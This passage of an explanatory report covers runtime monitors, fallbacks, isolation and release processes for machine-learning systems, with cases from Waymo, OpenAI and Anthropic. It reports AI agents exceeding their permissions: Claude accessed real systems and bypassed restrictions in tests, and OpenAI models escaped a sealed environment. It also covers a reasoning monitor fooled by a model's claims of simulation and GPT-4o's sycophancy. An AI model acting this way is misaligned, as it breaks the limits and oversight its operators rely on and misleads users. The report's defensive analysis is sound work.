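| A device loses a colour channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Design: input validation |
| A car enters fog outside its domain | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Design: domain monitor and fallback |
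| A car meets an object that nobody listed | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | Design: detector of unfamiliar inputs, second sensor |
| An agent takes an unforeseen action on a live website | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Design: permissions and isolation |
| A hospital and a developer define sepsis differently | Yes | Only with the hospital's labels | No | No | Process |

The main safeguard is rarely the only one. For example, developers still have to test whether the app detects a lost colour channel. The conditions a system can recognise may also change. A car without a visibility sensor may be unable to recognise fog until one is added.

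### Checks on inputs and conditions

Input validation is the set of checks a program runs on an input before passing it to the model. The flower app can check that the file opens, that the picture has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, and that no channel is zero in every pixel. If only the last check fails, the device has probably lost a channel, and the app can ask the visitor to exchange the device. These checks take little computation, and engineers can state exactly which inputs pass. But a photograph with its red and blue channels swapped also passes, as does a sharp picture of a dog, because both have the right size and format.

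A monitor of the operational design domain checks whether current conditions are within the limits for which developers designed the system. It may use sensors that the model does not. A car's monitor might measure visibility and end automated driving when it drops below 100 metres. If visibility then hovers around 100 metres, the car could switch back and forth every few seconds, so engineers might require 150 metres before automated driving resumes. A monitor can enforce only the limits it can measure, so if the domain excludes icy roads but no sensor detects ice, automated driving may continue on an icy road.

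Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check for differences from the training data without anyone having to specify those differences in advance. A simple detector checks whether properties such as brightness are within their usual range in the training images. Others examine the numbers the model computes while processing an image, and raise an alarm if these differ from the numbers for images the model got right.

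### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.5% of a system's inputs lie outside its domain. A monitor catches 95% of them, but it also raises a false alarm for 2% of the inputs inside the domain. Among 100,000 inputs, the results are as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Inside the domain | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

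Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms, about 19%, are right. Catching all 500 of the inputs outside the domain would raise that share to only 20%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 2% to just under 0.5%.

Whether 19% is good enough depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. At the garden, about one visitor in 40 would have to take another photograph, a small nuisance. A car that checks ten camera images a second would have a false alarm about every five seconds, and could not brake for each one. Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the car brakes. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate from 2% to eight in a million, but consecutive images are similar, so one odd reflection may set off all three.

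Another remedy is to follow a quick check with a more thorough one. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training for cases where its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first check flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of and no others as severe. This approach works better for searching old records than for landing an aircraft, when there is little time for a second check.

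### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model's domain required, among other things, that the aircraft be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64%) met the limits on position and angle, so the researchers discarded the rest before training.

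The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with these limits. It could not enforce the domain's ban on fog and rain, because the dataset did not record the weather. The input monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the image if any was extreme compared with the training images. The model monitor compared values from the network's last layer with those for correct detections in training.

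The team then tested the monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 other runways. It counted a result as wrong if the model missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or reported a false one. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the error rate among images that passed the monitors.

| Monitors | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
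|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and model | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halved the number of wrong results that got through. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is almost the sum of the monitors' separate gains, so the monitors caught largely different errors. But the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, and most of those rejections were needless. Rejecting as many images at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of errors, compared with 9.7 for the monitors. The error rate among the images that passed was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% without monitors.

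Some of the needless rejections are acceptable. The domain monitor should reject an image from outside the permitted approach even if the model's output is correct, because nobody designed the model for that case. The monitors were also deliberately simple.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths, and left the flight data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the changes. These are four of the results at medium strength, again as shares of all images:

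| Alteration | Wrong results without a monitor | Wrong results accepted by input monitor | Correct results rejected by input monitor | Wrong results accepted by model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-focus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% |
| Random noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% |

The input monitor rejected every image with medium out-of-focus blur or noise, which eliminated the errors but left the aircraft without runway detection. The same monitor missed most errors caused by frosted blur, probably because this blur changes the four measured properties less. Developers therefore cannot assume that a monitor that detects one kind of blur will detect another. The model monitor, the most selective on ordinary images, caught few of the errors on altered images.

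Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many usable images are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems. Their results support using several kinds of monitor, but not relying on these monitors to make an inaccurate model safe.

### Tuning a monitor with simulated drift

Developers have to choose a monitor's alarm threshold before they have any failures from real use. The Software Engineering Institute's tool Portend simulates those failures. *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation* (Hansen, Echeverria and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use it to alter test data in increasing steps, measure how the model's performance responds, and set an alarm threshold for a quantity they can measure while the model is in use.

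The researchers based that quantity on Average Threshold Confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy on new inputs without labels for them. Many models output a confidence score with each answer. Developers choose a cut-off so that the share of held-out inputs with scores above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. The share of new inputs with scores above the same cut-off is then the estimated accuracy.

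The following hypothetical figures show how this could work for the garden, if the staff want an alarm when accuracy drops below 85%:

| Strength of simulated blur | Actual accuracy | Share above the confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 78% | 83% |

The estimate is too optimistic for blurred photographs. If the developers set the alarm at an estimate of 85%, it would go off only when actual accuracy had dropped to about 81%. The simulation shows that they should set it at about 87.4%. They also need enough photographs for each estimate, since an estimate from only 200 is typically off by about 2.3 percentage points from chance alone.

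Hansen and colleagues tried Portend on a neural network that estimates a drone's position from camera images. They report that Portend effectively detected when drift had reduced performance below a threshold. The trial used simulated drift, so it is better evidence that developers can tune a monitor to known changes than that the monitor will detect unknown ones. A change that makes the model wrong but leaves its confidence high would not raise an alarm.

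### Channels that fail together

Monitors detect trouble, but they do not supply a right answer. A second channel, such as a radar beside a camera, can do so when the first channel fails. If two channels each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million uses. But fog, a power fault or a gap in shared training data can affect both at once. If β is the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause, and p is each channel's failure rate, both fail at a rate of about

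βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about once in 10,000 uses. This is 100 times the rate for independent channels. A third channel with the same common cause would hardly help, because the first term would remain. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a common cause, joint failures occur about once in 500,000 uses, twice the rate for independent channels.

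The largest gains therefore come from making the channels different. Running the same network on two computers can protect against a broken computer but not against an error in the network. As Pai explains, a model that no longer learns always gives the same response to the same input, so both copies will make the same mistake on the same image. A second network trained on the same sharp photographs might share the first network's weakness on blurred images.

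Engineers also have to choose what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes needlessly almost twice as often as with one channel. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes needlessly less often but misses more obstacles.

A model may not need to be as reliable when the system has another safeguard. In Pai's example of an aircraft that looks for No Entry signs while taxiing, the pilot is the main safeguard, and the system alerts the pilot in case they are distracted. Engineers could therefore classify a missed alert as a minor failure and set a lenient limit on the model's failures. But fog can hide a sign from both the pilot and the camera, so the two safeguards are not fully independent.

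### Fallbacks and the San Francisco power cut

After an alarm, the fallback has to be safe in the conditions that triggered the alarm, and the system needs enough time to carry it out. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots is about 77 seconds from the runway at three nautical miles, but only about two seconds away at 0.08 nautical miles. Handing control to the pilots may therefore work at the first distance but be useless at the second.

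A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

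According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

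The confirmation check had worked in smaller outages, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how it can suddenly fail. If a support team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 4, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number received to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Testing a single car at a dark intersection, even thousands of times, would not reveal this problem.

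Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. In the previous calculation's terms, the power cut was a common cause, and it also disabled the shared fallback.

Judged by the four questions, this is mainly a failure that system design should catch. Waymo could name the condition, recognise it in use and limit its effects, and it could have simulated many simultaneous requests. Its first remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer checks mean a shorter queue, but Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution, so it has to show that the cars remain safe without them. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency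 procedures, which are a matter for the organisation because they cover who answers an alarm and how quickly.

### Permissions and isolation

An agent can fail in more ways than its developers can list, so it makes sense to limit the damage any failure can do. An agent that prepares a payroll report needs to read the salaries but not to change them. If it has to send emails, the system can cap them at 20 an hour, so that a mistake somebody notices after two hours has affected at most 40 emails. Such limits work whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, found an unexpected shortcut or recognised that it was in a test.

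Tests of agents need similar limits. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a flaw in a server's software, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

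This measure does not require Anthropic to predict the next unintended action. However, tests with imitation websites may show less accurately how Claude behaves on real ones, and obvious imitations may make it easier for the model to recognise the test. Developers can reduce these problems by making the simulated tools realistic or by allowing access only to selected websites. After release, an agent that books travel or fills in forms needs the live web, so permissions and confirmation steps have to replace complete isolation.

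The actions in the October report were considerably less severe than the earlier incidents in hacking tests with an accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now recommends several:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
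- The instructions state which targets and actions the model may use.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it has none.
- A monitor with access to the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic ends the run if the model exceeds its permitted scope.

Anthropic also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If a configuration error gives the model access, the claim that it has none is false and may lead it to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction still applies.

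Reviewing a run after it ends can reveal a problem but cannot prevent it. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the runs had ended. Its new monitor can block an action before the agent's tool carries it out, end the task and alert a person.

Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but the company believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents. The main advantage of isolation is that it can work even against failures nobody has thought of. But it can also fail. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed test environment.

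### Testing the monitors and fallbacks

Monitors, fallbacks and isolated environments can all have faults, so developers still have to test them, but some are much easier to test than the model they protect. For example, the limits on a landing aircraft's position and angles are a minimum and a maximum for each of six numbers. Engineers can test a value just inside and just outside each limit with 24 cases, and they can read the code that makes the comparison. Dario and colleagues note that developers can verify and certify monitors with fixed rules. This is harder for monitors that learned from data. Even a perfect rule depends on an accurate position from the sensor.

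Testing a model and its learned monitor separately can take fewer tests than testing the whole system. If the model fails in fewer than 0.1% of uses, and the monitor misses fewer than 1% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs less than once in 100,000 uses. By the zero-failure bound, the first claim requires 2,995 tests without a failure and the second requires 299, which gives at least 90% confidence that both claims hold. Testing the whole system against a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests.

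The 299 tests have to be cases in which the model fails, and they have to resemble its failures in use. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would take about 299,000 uses to produce them naturally, which cancels the saving. Testers can produce failures faster by adding blur or noise, but the result then covers only the failures they know how to cause. For example, one monitor caught out-of-focus blur but missed frosted blur, so testing it only on out-of-focus blur could be very misleading.

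Anthropic tested its monitors on records of three of the incidents. The new monitors that block actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably, and the filter that guards autonomous actions in its products would have blocked two of the three. Another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The monitor and the model therefore shared a common cause of failure. A monitor that checks network traffic would be more independent, because a connection to a real server looks the same whatever the model writes about it.

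Developers should test fallbacks by triggering them on purpose. They can cover a camera, disconnect a sensor or send a false alarm, and then check whether the system reaches a safe state in time. They should also trigger the fallback in many copies of the system at once and make the support team unavailable. Before an evaluation in an isolated environment, Anthropic recommends having the model look for a way out under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment that can contain the model if it escapes the first.

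## Failures that organisational process should catch

A monitor can detect that half of the garden's devices have lost a colour channel, but somebody still has to read the alarm and replace the devices. Organisational process is the set of agreements about who does this work, both during development and after release. It has to catch the failures that developers cannot reproduce in a test and the system cannot detect in use. Many of these failures happen because no single team has all the relevant facts, or because something changes after release.

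| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Teams define success differently | A hospital and a developer date the onset of sepsis differently | Agreed requirements |
| A descriptor is out of date | The garden buys devices with less memory | Named owner for each descriptor |
| Nobody answers an alarm | The blur alarm goes to a developer who has left | Named owner for each alarm |
| A new version has an unforeseen fault | A chatbot starts to flatter its users | Staged release, then rollback to the old version |
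| Two harmless changes cause a failure together | A new prediction method triggers an old driving rule | Change control |
| Only outsiders see the failures | Cameras on school buses record passing cars | Incident reporting |
| Developers overlook their own weak points | A company's monitoring is weaker than it believes | Outside review |

### Owners for descriptors and alarms

The best owner for a descriptor is usually the person who first learns of a change. If the person who buys the garden's devices chooses a cheaper one, they should update the production environment descriptor before ordering it, so that a program can check the device's memory while there is still time to choose another. A third person has to be responsible for handling a failed check, or the buyer and the developers may each expect the other to solve the problem.

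An alarm's owner also needs a deadline for responding and the authority to switch the system off. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, so an alarm that needs an answer within an hour requires at least five people, even without allowing for holidays. Most practitioners whom Lewis and colleagues interviewed could not name a colleague in operations, so many teams may not have even one person to answer an alarm.

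Change control means that somebody reviews and records each change, including which other parts of the system depend on it. Changes can interact, so testing each one on its own is not enough. Such interactions contributed to both failures described next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

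OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

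Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old version. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

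The company therefore had to weigh good figures against a few people's unease, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak evidence about flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the flattery then shows up as an improvement in the A/B test.

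Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. If OpenAI had linked each requirement in the spec to a test, as car manufacturers do, it would have seen that it had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for only about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

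OpenAI then announced that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates first. It also promised to announce subtle updates, because it had said little about this one.

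A team can give testers' objections more weight without giving testers a veto. If serious faults are rare, most objections may be false alarms, as with a runtime monitor, and blocking every update testers dislike would delay many sound ones. Instead, the team could respond to an objection by writing a test for whatever seems wrong. In April 2025, testing the model on conversations in which users present bad plans might have confirmed the testers' suspicion before release.

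### How much harm a staged release prevents

In a staged release, developers give the new version to a small share of users and expand it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the version fails in a share p of uses, somebody reports a share q of the failures, and staff act after k reports. On average, k/q failures will have occurred by then, however many people use the system. If there are u uses a day and withdrawal takes t days, the total number of failures is about

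k/q + u · p · t

In the table's example, the version fails in 0.1% of uses, users report 5% of failures, staff act after ten reports, and withdrawing the version takes a day.

| Uses per day | Time until the tenth report | Failures by then | Failures during withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 days | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 10 million | 29 minutes | 200 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

The small release prevents about 10,000 failures, but only if it lasts long enough. If the team expands it after a week, the fault will almost certainly reach everyone, because the team will have received three or four reports on average by then, and the chance that it has received ten is well below 1%.

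A staged release also needs a measure that changes when the failure occurs. People who enjoy flattery do not report it, so q was probably very low for the sycophantic update, and a longer A/B test with the same measures might not have helped. Harm that develops over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, could go unnoticed in a stage that lasts weeks.

Rollback works only if the team has kept the old version working. If an update has converted users' stored data to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it. Teams can find such problems by rolling back a version that is working normally.

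### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

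This explanation comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The following chronology combines that report with later documents and news coverage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's own monitoring finds |
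| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

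Waymo's monitoring found the problem before the first known traffic citation, but the company took 38 days to approve a fix and another 18 to install it everywhere. NHTSA said in October that the cars drove about two million miles a week, which comes to some 16 million miles over those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, while the company was still installing the fix. Installing a fix in stages protects against a faulty repair but leaves the original fault in some cars for longer.

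The fix stopped the software from putting the priority rule above the duty to wait, but the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest after both the update and the recall.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on the 12 January incident. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Fixing the priority rule could not have prevented the car from passing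 the bus, because it had stopped correctly and drove on after the agent gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is a request for information and does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

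Without the total and the dates, outsiders cannot calculate how much the fix helped. The fix was completed only eight weeks after the first known event, and much more time has passed since then. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those eight weeks and 60 in the next 40 weeks. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and few school buses run in summer.

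In a memo of 20 November, quoted by School Transportation News, Austin's school district counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November and demanded that the cars stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Some of those violations may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

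In 2026, Waymo did narrow its operational design domain in response to two other faults. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy, according to an NHTSA notice. They could also enter closed construction zones on freeways, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix, according to another. The same approach in Austin would have meant losing about eight hours of service each school day, but it would have kept the cars away from most school buses while Waymo looked for other causes.

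### When monitored use counts as evidence

Data from real use can show whether a system is safe or a fix has worked, but only if they fit the claim. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often use records collected for monitoring or legal compliance to compare systems, a purpose the records do not suit. They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true for the data to support the claim. It addresses five mismatches, applied here to Waymo's study of its own crash rate:

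| Mismatch | Question to settle first | Answer in Waymo's study |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the measured outcome represent the ability in question? | Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments |
| Exposure | How many opportunities for failure were there? | 271.3 million miles without a human driver |
| Domain | Which conditions does the claim cover? | Five urban areas, with almost no snow |
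| Capture | How do events get into the data? | Mandatory crash reports for Waymo, police records for human drivers |
| Governance | Who controls the data, and who can check them? | Waymo, which publishes its mileage and a list of crashes |

Waymo calculated the following rates for driving up to the end of June 2026. Each rate is the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

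| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the types of road where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local human rate, but would be only 66% below the Phoenix rate.

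The result also depends on which crashes are recorded. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, but an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. The study raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable over time, at 80% after 7.1 million miles (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) and 79% after 56.7 million (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026), but it varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

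Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the company that runs a system has the best data but also an interest in the result. The independent study of about 50 million miles mentioned earlier, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used federal crash reports and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that people would normally report to the police, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin.

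The Austin result is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average crash rate for human drivers, a driver would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and could not calculate rates for other companies because they had not published enough data. It considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of robotaxis.

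Raw counts and rates can move in different directions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly number of recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate also has a mismatch, because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

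Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could be safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the current level of safety, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers cover.

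The most important limitation for the school-bus case is that these rates count only crashes. Driving past a stopped bus does not count unless the car hits something, so the known violations had no effect on the rates. As with the driving system in fog, a good average can hide a dangerous fault. Waymo does not use the crash rates to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

Lin and colleagues propose the evaluation contract but have not tested whether it improves decisions. Their most practical advice is to decide before release what data a later evaluation will need. If the garden's app does not record which device took each photograph, nobody can work out afterwards whether one batch of devices caused the errors.

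### Safety arguments, standards and law

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a certain use in a certain environment. Test results are only part of that evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build such an argument for a machine learning component in six stages:

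1. Define what the component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Translate this into requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the design choices.
5. Verify the model against its requirements.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the result.

At each stage, developers add a part of the argument and state its assumptions. For example, the whole system may need to locate pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. This can become a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. If verification fails, the team may have to return to the data or even change the requirement.

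Under AMLAS, developers should also account for human behaviour in the analysis, for instance because people may trust a machine too readily. This would apply to remote assistance. Suppose a car asks for help at 5% of the school buses it meets, and remote agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. If the car always follows the answer and every wrong answer makes it drive on, it will illegally pass one bus in 1,000 even if its software is perfect, and tests of the car alone would miss this.

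The method takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given and leaves their justification to a wider safety case. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits a pedestrian detector better than a language model that works as an agent.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary specification for manufacturers. It supplements two older standards, one for faults in electronic systems and one for hazards that occur when nothing is broken. Like AMLAS, it calls for an assurance argument and covers requirements, data and testing. It also covers measures during operation, such as monitoring the system and reassessing its safety.

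The European Union's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system against criteria set in advance. They must also consider risks revealed by data collected after release.

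Article 72 requires providers to plan how they will collect and analyse those data, a process known as post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

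The Act would have covered neither case well. Cars have their own approval rules, and passing a school bus without hurting anyone would probably not count as a serious incident. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, although developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including reporting serious incidents. Organisations that want to learn from near misses therefore have to collect more than the law requires.

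### Paperwork, public exposure and irreversible harm

All these measures can turn into paperwork. A team can name an owner who never looks at the descriptor, or write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite having a written rule against sycophancy. Documents are more likely to affect decisions if, for example, the team states in advance which results block a release and records who overruled them and why.

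An organisation can also test its process by sending false alarms at random times and counting how many the owners answer by the deadline. If the owners answer 29 in a row on time, the organisation can be 95% confident, by the zero-failure bound, that they miss the deadline for fewer than 10% of alarms, provided that they cannot tell false alarms from real ones.

Another objection is that a staged release uses the public to find faults. OpenAI's volunteers can agree to try an unfinished model, but the pupils in Austin did not agree to share the road with Waymo's cars. The usual reply is that a full release would expose more people, and that delay can also cause harm. At the human crash rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have led to 841 more crashes with injuries. That evidence is a strong argument for continuing now, but nobody had it when the first cars drove without a human driver.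 It also doesn't justify tolerating a known fault that the company could avoid by excluding certain hours or roads. The case for an early stage is stronger if earlier evidence shows that the risk is limited and bystanders are protected.

The evidence that these measures work comes mainly from individual cases. Monitoring and rollback ended the GPT-4o problem within days. Waymo's monitoring found its fault early, but the cars continued to pass school buses after the fix, and complaints from schools and a federal investigation kept attention on the problem. These cases suggest that such measures can shorten a failure, but estimating how many failures they prevent would require a comparison with similar organisations that lack them.

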